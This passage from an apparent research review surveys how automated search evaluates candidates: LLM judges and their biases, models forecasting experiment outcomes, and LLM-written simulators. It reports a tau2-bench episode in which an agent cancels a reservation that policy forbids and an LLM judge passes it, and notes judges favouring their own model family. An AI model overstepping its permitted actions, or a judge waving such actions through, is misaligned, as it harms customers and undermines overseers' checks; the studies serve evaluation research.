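Nagl and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They had three reviewers grade each of 45 exam solutions without knowing who wrote it. Fifteen solutions came from people working alone, 15 from people with AI help and 15 from models. Scores from the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. The judge was neither harsher nor more generous than the reviewers overall, but its score for a typical solution was 10.8 points out of 100 away from their average. The reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points.

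That correlation of 0.76 may not reflect legal understanding, because a much simpler measure came close to it. METEOR, a 2005 formula that scores a text by its overlap with a reference text, correlated with the reviewers' average at about 0.72 on the same solutions. German exam answers follow a strict template, so good ones share many phrases with the reference. A search could presumably exploit METEOR by copying those phrases without applying the law to the facts.

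GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed Calderon and colleagues' replacement test on human-written solutions, each matching three of the five reviewers. On model-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini matched none of them, and all six judges did worse than on human-written ones. The samples are too small to prove that any judge can replace a reviewer, because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 solutions and the test calls for at least 50. The confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Small samples also make a judge more likely to fail the test, but GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers fell too, to 0.64 on model-written solutions.

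The maths and law results may point in opposite directions because the studies used different kinds of model-written text. Mao and colleagues asked weak and strong models to imitate students. In the legal study, the stronger models sometimes wrote more than 2,000 words of well-formed analysis that barely applied the law to the facts, and fluent text can hide a missing step. Neither study tested this explanation. In automated search, models write all the candidates, so testing a judge only on human work could make it look better than it will be in use.

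Agreement is better on simpler legal questions, and the errors are of a different kind. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* passed only about 3% of incorrect answers but failed 15% of correct ones, sometimes because an accurate answer lacked detail. Where good candidates are rare, this strictness is less harmful than the leniency Mao and colleagues saw. In German tax law, *SteuerLLM* (2026) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.718 between a judge and the average human score on 59 statements, although individual graders disagreed substantially.

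### Evaluators that disagree about the same agent

Judging an AI agent that takes actions is harder, because the conversation may go well while the action is wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studies this with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. In one episode, a customer asks to cancel a flight reservation that the airline's policy doesn't let the agent cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark's scoring fails the episode because the final database doesn't match the correct one, but an LLM judge, which reads the transcript, passes it.

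Im ran 2,160 episodes. When GPT-4.1-mini judged the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Nearly all the disagreement came from episodes that the benchmark failed, 92.3% of which the judge passed.

To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict, then settled their disagreements. Im also tried a simple rule that uses no model. The rule is given whether the agent should change the database at all in each task, and it fails the episode if the agent does the opposite. The table shows results on the labelled episodes, with the first column weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. The judges in the table read full transcripts.

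| Evaluator | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |

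The policy document barely affected GPT-4.1-mini. It made GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, catch every forbidden change but also reject most of the good work.

The table makes the simple rule look better than it is, because forbidden changes are what the rule detects. In 53 episodes, people judged that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, and the rule caught only 24 of them. Most of the others were changes the agent was supposed to make but made incorrectly or at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34 of the 53. The rule and the model would probably complement each other, though Im did not test them together.

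No evaluator was better at judging whether the agent had followed the policy than a rule that marked every episode compliant, which would agree with people 69% of the time. The human labels on this question are also weak. Even after the annotators met to align their criteria, their kappa was 0.306, compared with 0.686 on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. The 11 forbidden changes are a small sample, one annotator was the study's author, and the other worked for the same organisation.

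A judge can also err when its developer leaves needed information out of the prompt. In the same study, a GPT-4.1-mini checker had to approve some agents' database changes in advance, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, the order's status began at character 950, so even a more capable checker would have missed it. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the grounds that nobody had confirmed the status.

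### Position, length and family resemblance

One judging error that has nothing to do with the subject is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Researchers measure it by swapping the two answers and checking whether the verdict changes. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges this way on 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. On average, the judges chose whichever response came first, in both orders, 15.0% of the time, and whichever came second 4.2% of the time.

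A common remedy is to ask for both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict, though this doubles the number of judgments needed. It also can't correct errors that don't depend on order, such as a preference for length. Judges in this study chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap between judges and people was 9.1 percentage points when one response was at least twice as long as the other, and close to zero when the lengths were similar. Longer responses often contain more information, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length. Yang and colleagues tested that effect more directly by adding harmless filler to answers, and found that the filler still influenced judges.

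Judges also tend to favour responses from their own family of models. Mikhailov and colleagues found this in 9 of the 12 combinations of judge and related model they tested, with a preference of 5 to 11 percentage points. The preference doesn't extend to every related model. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but disfavoured those of GPT-4, an older model from the same company, by 7 points. The preference was larger for naturalness and overall quality than for safety. In an automated search, where the same model may generate and judge the candidates, this preference could systematically raise scores.

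A change of layout can alter a model judge's grade. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, tested judges on answers rewritten in ways that shouldn't affect their grades, such as adding blank lines or extra spaces. On most of the benchmarks, judges were less reliable when the layout changed than when the answer was paraphrased. The study used only 10 to 16 items per benchmark, so it is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how common it is.

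Combining different judges in a panel often fails to cancel out errors from the biases above. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with each other more than with people (kappas of 0.46 and 0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one. Their majority vote scored slightly below the best single judge, and larger panels did worse still. Each comparison had only one human annotator, so some of these apparent shared errors may be cases where another person would have sided with the judges. But the mixed panels that Yang and colleagues tested also made shared errors.

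Judges can also debate instead of voting. When Yang and colleagues paired the weakest judge with stronger ones for up to three rounds, accuracy rose by around 30 percentage points from the first round. Some of that gain could come from the software rather than the debate, because their program recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a judge's first-round verdict, and it didn't record how often that happened.

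A judge's explanation is little help in spotting its errors. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the explanations for verdicts that disagreed with the human label and asked which response each explanation favoured. The explanation supported the judge's verdict in 87% of cases and the human label in only 2%. Checking that the explanation matches the verdict would therefore miss most of these errors.

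### What makes judges more accurate

Information about the right outcome can help more than a stronger model. In Im's study, a rule that used one fact about each task recognised correctly handled tasks at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, though the difference was within the margin of error. A reference solution provides much more information, but Mao and colleagues' results show that a judge given one can still mark badly.

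Specific criteria also help. Nagl and colleagues found the best agreement on dimensions with structured criteria and the worst on presentation and form. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) replaced one judge of the whole solution with five narrower ones, one that checked the final answer and four that each looked for a particular kind of faulty step. Together they reached an F1 score of 0.93 on the development set, where 1 would mean no false passes or false fails. The score may be somewhat optimistic because it comes from development data.

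Splitting an evaluation into separate calls doesn't always help. *PRIMEAPE* tested judges that assessed relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality either in one call or in five, one for each. Separate calls made almost no difference on average, and they made the judges less accurate when the judges also had to explain their assessments. A likely reason is that "naturalness" is no easier to define in its own prompt, whereas a judge can check an algebraic step in isolation.

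Developers can also train a model specifically to judge, as the *GDPval* team did with its grader. Training on other skills may also help. *S2J* (2025) cites an earlier model, DeepSeek-GRM, whose developers improved its judging by training it on a large amount of general data that made it better at solving problems.

### Do stronger models solve the problem?

Stronger models are usually better judges, but the improvement is uneven. Yang and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was more accurate than the 1.7-billion-parameter version on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons (68% versus 46%), but not on a broader set (77% versus 78%). More accurate judges were also less biased, though all showed some bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest judge's verdicts, compared with 12% to 15% for the four MiniMax models in the study.

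A newer or more expensive model isn't always the safer choice of judge. Dev and colleagues edited 16 transcripts of AI agents to introduce violations of a rubric. GPT-4o, from 2024, caught 14 of them, and the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. A difference of three transcripts is too small to rank the models, but the result doesn't support assuming that a newer judge is better. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on tau2-bench also show that a more capable judge can make false fails in place of false passes, depending on the prompt.

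The strongest evidence that models can judge quality comes from tasks with objective criteria, such as those in *MKA*, where a judge already agrees with experts 96% of the time. Better models may well remove most of the remaining errors on such tasks. Where experts disagree about what counts as good work, a stronger model can't resolve the disagreement by itself, because someone still has to choose the standard.

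It seems natural that judges would fail most on tasks they can't solve themselves. *S2J* supports part of this idea, finding that better solvers were better judges and that models with similar problem-solving ability judged about equally well. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that models averaged below 40% accuracy on legal reasoning in Polish procurement law, and that a model's grading of the answers diverged substantially from people's grading.

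A model that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it. *S2J* found that models often misjudged solutions to problems they could solve, and Mao and colleagues' judges made large errors on school maths, which current models solve almost perfectly. A judge that knows the right answer can still fail to follow someone else's reasoning or misjudge how serious a mistake is. In the German law study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about ten points higher than GPT-5.4-mini on the exams, but matched one fewer human reviewer when grading them.

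Evidence is scarcest for tasks that are too hard for both the judge and most people. Many of the best results above depend on a reference solution or objective criteria that an expert wrote in advance. A search for a new proof or a better battery has no reference solution, and experts may disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, as they did with the research-level proofs.

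## Models that predict the result of an experiment that has not been run

Forecasts of measurable results are easier to check than grades, although each check still takes an experiment. An LLM judge might give a battery charging schedule 8 out of 10, while a predictor might forecast that the battery will last 1,100 cycles. If the battery then fails after 700 cycles, the forecast was 400 cycles too high, but someone would have to decide what the 8 means before checking it against the same result.

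Developers can describe an experiment to a general model and ask it to predict the result. The prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives the experiment's budget, the scoring method, a reference version, the proposed change and any earlier experiments in the same programme. The model must return its median estimate of the gain from a single run, without using tools or searching the web. Alternatively, developers can train a model on descriptions of many past experiments and their measured results, so that it can predict a numerical result from a new description.

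### Training a model to turn text into a number

*Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict the efficiency of Google's computing clusters. Efficiency here is the number of instructions a cluster's machines execute per second for each unit of computing resource they use. Google already has a detailed simulation, or digital twin, that calculates this number by reloading a cluster's recorded state and running the scheduler from Borg, the system that assigns jobs to the machines. Each run takes 1 to 18 hours.

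The model's input is a text file that lists the cluster's name and location, the time, the scheduler's settings, the mix of machines and how various jobs have performed on them. For conventional regression, an engineer would have to fit all this into a fixed-size table and redo the table whenever a new type of machine arrived. The files average about 270,000 characters, and job records make up nearly all of that. The model reads only the first 2,000 or so tokens (word fragments), so the most important items should come first.

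The model writes its prediction one symbol at a time. For example, it writes 72.5 as a plus sign, the digits 7, 2 and 5, and an exponent of −1. Sampling several predictions gives a spread as well as an estimate, and the spread tends to be wider where the errors are larger.

The model has the architecture of a language model but never trained on ordinary text, so everything it encodes about clusters comes from logged runs, of which there were 28,000 to 56,000 per cluster each month. It has 60 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.9 with the digital twin's results, and 0.99 in the best case. After further training on only 512 runs from an unfamiliar cluster, it predicted results there about as well as on a cluster it had already trained on. A model trained from scratch on the same 512 runs did worse.

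The tests may make the method look better than it would be elsewhere. The researchers used the 40 clusters with the widest spread of results, where results are easier to rank. They also chose test runs at random from the same periods as the training runs, so many test runs probably had close neighbours in the training data. They report a squared error 100 times lower than that of "tabular approaches", but the comparison is with the theoretical best for a predictor that sees only the scheduler's settings. An engineer could give a conventional model much more information than that.

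The model also inherits any errors in the digital twin, and it needs a lot of data. Running 512 simulations in sequence would take between three weeks and just over a year. Google already had the results in its logs, but a laboratory that needs four days for each battery test would not have that many results available.

*Regression Language Models for Code* (Akhauri, Song and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to computer programs, this time starting from a pretrained language model. The 300-million-parameter model predicts how much memory a program will use, how fast code will run on a graphics processor and how accurate a neural network will be. Its rank correlation was above 0.9 on one set of competition programs, but a single model covering 24 programming languages averaged only somewhat above 0.5. The usual training method does not directly account for how far a wrong number is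 from the right one, so *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) trains the same models further with reinforcement learning.

### Which of two research ideas will work better?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers took the ideas and results from conference papers, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises related papers.

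In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. The table shows how often each predictor picked the better idea.

| Test | Pairs | Fine-tuned model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, full test | 1,585 | 77.0% | 51.9% (GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning) |
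| Wen and colleagues, language research | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% (majority of five experts) |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished projects | 33 | 63.6% | – |
| Mule and colleagues, language tasks | 869 | 77.1% | 61.1% (GPT-5) |
| Mule and colleagues, other fields, 2024 onwards | 705 | 49.1% (best version) | 46.0% (GPT-5) |

Both studies showed the models each pair of ideas in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so a score near 50% can still reflect some knowledge.

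The model got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the experts got 22, a difference of only seven pairs. With so few pairs, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction, much less than they might spend before committing to a project.

The drop in the last row is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. The ideas came from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, and the papers were more recent. Mule and colleagues also excluded pairs with very similar scores from the main test but not from this one. On the kind of pairs Wen and colleagues used, their best model scored 67.5%, which is higher than GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning but lower than the 77% that Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned system reached on its own test set.

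### Rating ideas before and after carrying them out

Many systems for generating research ideas have a judge score the written proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether human experts' scores predict results. Experts had already rated proposals for new prompting methods, some written by human researchers and some by an LLM agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of these ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from the agent, to people with research experience to carry out.

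Each person spent 103 hours on average carrying out one idea and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and code. All scores in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
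|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four criteria. AI ideas initially scored higher than human ideas but ended up scoring lower, though the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point.

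The study offers little evidence that the experts' early ratings were useful for choosing between ideas. The human ideas kept roughly the same average on three criteria, but that average doesn't show whether experts could tell which ideas would succeed. The correlation between expected and observed effectiveness was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. The samples were too small to rule out a true correlation of around 0.5, and disagreement among the final reviewers would also weaken the observed correlation.

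One reason is that experts often assumed a proposal's experiments would succeed when they rated it. Once they had results, they also noticed missing comparisons and how much computing the experiments needed. Six AI ideas also changed when the people carrying them out replaced the proposed human raters with automatic grading, but removing these ideas from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

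Making an LLM judge agree more closely with the experts would not solve this problem. A judge that reproduced their early ratings perfectly would favour AI ideas by 1.2 points on effectiveness, when those ideas turned out to be 0.7 points worse. Training on measured outcomes avoids copying the experts' mistakes. Wen and colleagues' model was right on 21 of 33 unpublished pairs, which appear to come from these same projects, but that is too few to rule out luck.

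### Forecasts in the natural and social sciences

BrainBench (2024), an early test in neuroscience, had models choose between a real abstract and a copy with altered results. According to Wen and colleagues, even a small fine-tuned model could get more than 80% right. This is easier than forecasting because the model is shown the correct result and only has to recognise it.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) is a harder test, with 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models read a description of the set-up and predicted the outcome by choosing from a list, writing an answer or giving a number. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Background information chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but background the models wrote themselves often lowered it.

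The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their stated confidence. A laboratory could therefore skip some experiments on the experts' advice, but it could not use the models' stated confidence to tell which of their forecasts to trust. The systems tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

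Results in the social sciences are more encouraging. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of many experimental effects, often more reliably than human experts. It also notes blind spots in forecasts of economic field experiments, especially on gender, ethnicity and social norms. Some researchers instead use a model to simulate each participant's answers, as Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*.

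Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect. She expressed effects in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome to compare different outcomes. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers.

| Forecast | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
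|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD | 0.035 |

Astra's errors are small partly because most effects are small. Predicting no effect every time would give a mean squared error of 0.040. Astra's squared error was 39% lower than that from predicting the average effect, and 55% lower on the questions where Vivalt could correct for sampling noise in the studies.

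Vivalt also found that the models' 80% ranges contained the true result about 80% of the time, and that errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. In *SciPredict*, by contrast, calibration was poor. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differ, and a range for an effect size may be easier to calibrate than a confidence rating for a specific answer.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

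A model can recall a result that was in its training data instead of predicting it, so most studies test models on results published after their training data end. Sehwag and colleagues used papers from after March 2025, but a fixed date works only for models whose training data stop before it. A later model could score higher on the same benchmark simply because it was trained on the papers.

Publication dates can also be misleading, since researchers often share findings in talks and drafts first. Vivalt searched for the earliest public release of each result and excluded studies whose findings had appeared too early. She also asked models to report any results they recalled. They reported none from the 39 remaining papers, but recognised some from the papers she had excluded.

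A description written after an experiment can reveal the result even to a model that has never seen the paper. Mule and colleagues checked their test descriptions by hand and corrected or removed those that still mentioned results. Vivalt's registered plans largely avoid this problem because researchers wrote them before they had the results.

Models can also exploit patterns in how researchers publish. Wen and colleagues took both ideas in each pair from the same paper, and papers usually report that their own new method beats older ones. A model could therefore score well by picking the newer idea. They checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer idea had won or lost. Mule and colleagues did find a preference for newer ideas among their easiest pairs. One of their models produced explanations that called an idea "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates.

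Testing on unpublished experiments gives the strongest protection, but such tests are small because someone has to run the experiments. Wen and colleagues' 33 pairs depended on projects that took about 100 hours each.

### How accurate does a forecast need to be?

A forecast can be wrong fairly often and still save experiments, provided the laboratory uses it only to choose what to test. Suppose forecasts and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The share of pairs that the forecasts put in the right order is then

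$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

If the laboratory tests only the candidate with the best forecast out of 100, that candidate will on average be $2.51\rho$ standard deviations better than a typical one. The last column below shows how many randomly chosen candidates the laboratory would have to test to find one as good, on average.

| Pairs in the right order | Correlation | Quality of the chosen candidate | Equivalent random tests |
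|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | +0.39 SD | fewer than 2 |
| 64% | 0.43 | +1.07 SD | about 4 |
| 77% | 0.75 | +1.88 SD | about 20 |
| 90% | 0.95 | +2.39 SD | about 70 |

A model with 64% accuracy, about what Wen and colleagues achieved on unpublished projects, would let one four-day battery test replace four, saving 12 days. That accuracy would be far too low for a final score, because more than a third of comparisons would be wrong.

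Forecasts will probably be less accurate in automated search than the table suggests. Published pairs often compare quite different methods, while a search produces many small variations on one program, and the best of these may perform almost equally well. A laboratory should therefore measure accuracy on its own candidates and check that forecasts save more tests than either random selection or fitted scoring programs would. Programs of the latter kind beat direct LLM forecasts in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

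## Simulators written by models as code

Once written, a simulator can score any number of candidates, while a forecast covers only one experiment. A simulator also shows the steps that lead to a result, such as the day a shop runs out of stock. Writing one by hand takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried having LLMs do it. The resulting program, called a code world model, tracks the state of a system and calculates how each action changes it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a program needs no LLM calls once it is running, unlike a simulation in which a model generates each response.

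### From written rules to a running program

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, describe how to build a code world model of a board or card game:

1. A program plays a few games with random moves and records every state, legal move, observation and reward.
2. An LLM reads the rules in plain language, along with these recordings, and writes a set of Python functions. They list the legal moves, calculate the next state after a move, set the odds of chance events such as dice rolls, decide what each player can see, and return the rewards.
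3. Each recorded move becomes a set of tests. Given the recorded state and move, the code should produce the recorded next state, legal moves and reward.
4. When a test fails, the error message goes back to the LLM, which revises the code.
5. The loop ends when the code passes every test or the budget runs out.

Transition accuracy is the share of tests the code passes. A planner, usually Monte Carlo tree search, then tries out many continuations inside the simulator and picks the move that leads to the best results, so the LLM never has to choose a move.

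### An inventory system with one missing rule

A simulator can do well on these tests and still lead to bad decisions. In an invented example, a shop sells 10 units a day and reorders when it runs out. Each delivery costs $36, storing a unit overnight costs $0.05, and each unit costs $2 to buy. The storeroom holds 60 units, and staff throw away whatever doesn't fit. An LLM writes a simulator that is correct except that it omits the storeroom's limit.

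The manager usually ordered 40 units, and only two deliveries in 1,000 recorded days overflowed the storeroom. The simulator predicts the next day's stock correctly on the other 998 days, so 99.8% of its one-step predictions are right. The two errors don't spread to later days, because each test starts from that day's recorded stock.

The manager then uses the simulator to choose an order size. If everything fits, an order of $10n$ units lasts $n$ days, and the average overnight stock is $5(n-1)$ units. The simulator therefore puts the daily cost of delivery and storage, in dollars, at

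$$\frac{36}{n} + 0.25\,(n-1),$$

which is lowest at $n = 12$, an order of 120 units. The real cost also includes the stock that staff throw away.

| Order size | Daily cost in the simulator | Real daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $9.75 | $9.75 |
| 60 | $7.25 | $7.25 |
| 80 | $6.25 | $13.92 |
| 120 | $5.75 | $27.25 |

Ordering 120 units wastes $120 of stock every six days, so the manager would have done better to ignore the simulator and keep ordering 40. The simulator's ranking of these four order sizes has a Spearman correlation of −0.8 with the true ranking. The manager seldom placed large orders, so the records contain little evidence of the rule, but the planner favours those orders because the simulator underestimates their cost.

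Lehrach and colleagues' loop would send the two failed tests back to the LLM, which might work out the rule. But if the storeroom had never overflowed, the simulator would have scored 100% and the loop would have had no failures to send back. In a real shop, theft and miscounts also cause mismatches, so a developer might reasonably accept 99.8%.

### How well the method works in games

Two systems from 2024, WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS, did much to establish this approach. WorldCoder explores an environment, records what happens, and revises its program until it explains everything recorded. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced GIF-MCTS, reports that WorldCoder's developers tested it on two grid worlds. GIF-MCTS uses a form of tree search to guide the revisions to its program.

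Lehrach and colleagues extended the method to games with chance and hidden cards. They tested it on ten games, including four they invented so that the LLM could not have seen them in training. In nine of the ten games, planning in the generated simulator did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. This is good evidence that the simulators are useful, but it doesn't show they are exact, since a planner with a slightly wrong simulator could still beat a weak player.

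Hidden information makes the simulator harder to check. In a card game, the LLM also writes a function that guesses the hidden cards from what a player has seen. The tests can confirm that a guess is consistent with the observations, but not that the function makes each guess with the right probability. If the recordings never reveal the hidden cards, the tests also can't check how the hidden state changes between moves. Real systems often have this problem. For example, a battery's voltage is easy to record, but much of the wear inside the cell is not.

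Later work has made these simulators easier to produce. *Code World Model* (2026) mentions follow-up projects that train small models to write them and use coding agents to build them for interactive benchmarks. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a planner can use a generated game without further training if the code implements the rules correctly.

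Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, examines whether a simulator that passes its tests is also correct when a planner uses it. For small games with fully described rules, simulators that passed tests on random games were also correct on the positions the planner visited. In Connect Four, the planner beat the LLM that wrote the simulator, choosing its own moves, by 29 games to 1.

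He then gave a small war game a rule that settles some games by comparing the two sides' remaining material. The rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A simulator without the rule could pass with 100% transition accuracy, and it was correct for at least 98% of the states its planner visited. But a planner using an equivalent hand-made simulator won only 40.4% of 4,800 games against a planner with the true rules, counting draws as half a win. When both planners had the true rules, the figure was 49.5%.

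If the missing rule comes up in a random game with probability $r$, and the tests cover $N$ random games, the expected harm from a rule that the tests never encounter is

$$c\,(1-r)^N,$$

where $c$ is how much the missing rule lowers the win rate, here 0.091. With $r = 0.025$, a sample of 20 games has a 60% chance of missing the rule, and a sample of 200 games has a chance of less than 1%. But if the rule came up in only one random game in 10,000, then 200 games would miss it 98% of the time.

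More recordings make it more likely that a faulty simulator fails its tests, but they may not help the LLM repair it. The two GPT-5.4 models that Aguilar Martín tested could translate written rules into code. But when the rules left out the tiebreak, the models did not work it out from recorded games, even when he chose examples to show it. The shop's manager could solve the problem by telling the LLM about the storeroom, but a battery researcher may not be able to supply the missing rule, because it may be one that nobody has written down.

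Aguilar Martín also found a better test. In a second game, which he designed to expose the problem, a faulty function for guessing the hidden state passed all 8,156 checks, but the planner that used it lost every game. When he replaced one of the test's 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner that had the true rules, four checks failed. For a real system, the equivalent would be to try out a good design, which someone would first have to find.

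### Building simulators of hospitals, shops and epidemics

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of simulated environments for AI agents, recommends code when a system has fixed rules that a program can express. Hospitals and supply chains only partly meet this condition, because patients and orders arrive at random and nobody has a complete list of the rules. WorldCoder revises its program until the program explains every recording, but no deterministic program can do that when demand is random. *CASSANDRA* (2026) used WorldCoder as a comparison for its own system, but could apply it only to the deterministic parts of an environment because profit was partly random.

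Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *G-Sim*, divide the work much as Janus does, with the LLM deciding on the simulator's parts and how they affect each other, and the data determining the numbers:

1. OpenAI's o1 model reads a description of the system and its variables and writes the simulator. For a hospital, this might include patient arrivals, bed allocation and discharges. It leaves quantities such as arrival rates as adjustable parameters.
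2. A fitting method adjusts the parameters to match recorded data. Ordinary gradient methods need to calculate how a small change in each parameter affects the error, which is difficult when a program contains random draws and whole numbers of patients. G-Sim's methods only need to run the program and compare its output with the data.
3. The fitted simulator is tested on data held back from the fitting.
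4. The errors for each variable become written feedback, for example that the simulator puts too many patients in intensive care at weekends. The LLM revises the structure and the loop returns to step 2.
5. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or earlier if several rounds bring no improvement, and G-Sim keeps the best simulator.

Users can choose between two fitting methods in step 2. Evolutionary search starts with 200 sets of parameters and recombines the best ones over ten generations. Simulation-based inference runs the simulator 1,000 times with different parameters and trains a neural network to infer the parameters from the output. This second method gives a range of plausible values for each parameter, but the range is trustworthy only if the simulator's structure is right.

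Holt and colleagues tested G-Sim on an epidemic, a shop with delayed deliveries, and a hospital with limited beds that treats three diseases. All the data came from simulators the researchers had designed by hand, so the experiments show how well G-Sim can reproduce another program, not a real hospital. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, which is roughly how far the predictions would have to move to match the true distribution, so lower is better.

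| Method | Epidemic | Shop | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (Transformer) trained on the data | 3.30 | 2.29 | 199 |
| LLM's first draft, parameters not fitted | 1.17 | 2.63 | 102 |
| First draft, parameters fitted by evolutionary search | 0.469 | 9.89 | 103 |
| G-Sim with evolutionary search | 0.405 | 1.55 | 101 |
| G-Sim with simulation-based inference | 0.351 | 1.22 | 5.24 |

The LLM's prior knowledge clearly helped, since its unfitted first draft beat the neural network on two of the three systems. The benefit of revising the structure is less clear. For the epidemic, most of the improvement came from fitting the parameters. For the hospital, revision made almost no difference with evolutionary search, and only simulation-based inference brought the error down. The shop results varied so much between runs that G-Sim's advantage over the neural network could be due to chance.

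Feedback can also lead the LLM to propose mechanisms that the original simulator lacks. In one logged round on the epidemic, o1 proposed extra randomness in recoveries and a recovery rate that depends on the number of infections. In the original simulator, each infected person recovers with the same fixed probability every day. A more complicated rule can still fit a small dataset well, and its difference from the original may become visible only when conditions change.

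### Interventions outside the data

Holt and colleagues built G-Sim to predict the effects of changes that don't appear in the data. They simulated lockdowns in the epidemic by temporarily cutting the infection rate to 5–30% of its normal value. G-Sim's infection curves closely followed those of the original simulator, although its training data contained no lockdowns.

This is an easier test than predicting the effect of a real lockdown, which would require knowing how much the lockdown lowers the infection rate. The researchers supplied that number themselves. They found the infection rate in both programs and multiplied it by the same amount. The result shows that G-Sim had written a usable infection rate and that the rest of its simulated epidemic responded correctly to the change.

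They also changed how long the shop waited for deliveries. At waits of four to six days, longer than in the training data, unfilled orders rose sharply in both simulators at similar times. The LLM had help here too, because its instructions already described the queue of incoming shipments and included the fact that each order has a delivery time. In the invented shop, the equivalent would be telling the LLM that the storeroom has a limit and leaving it to fit the number.

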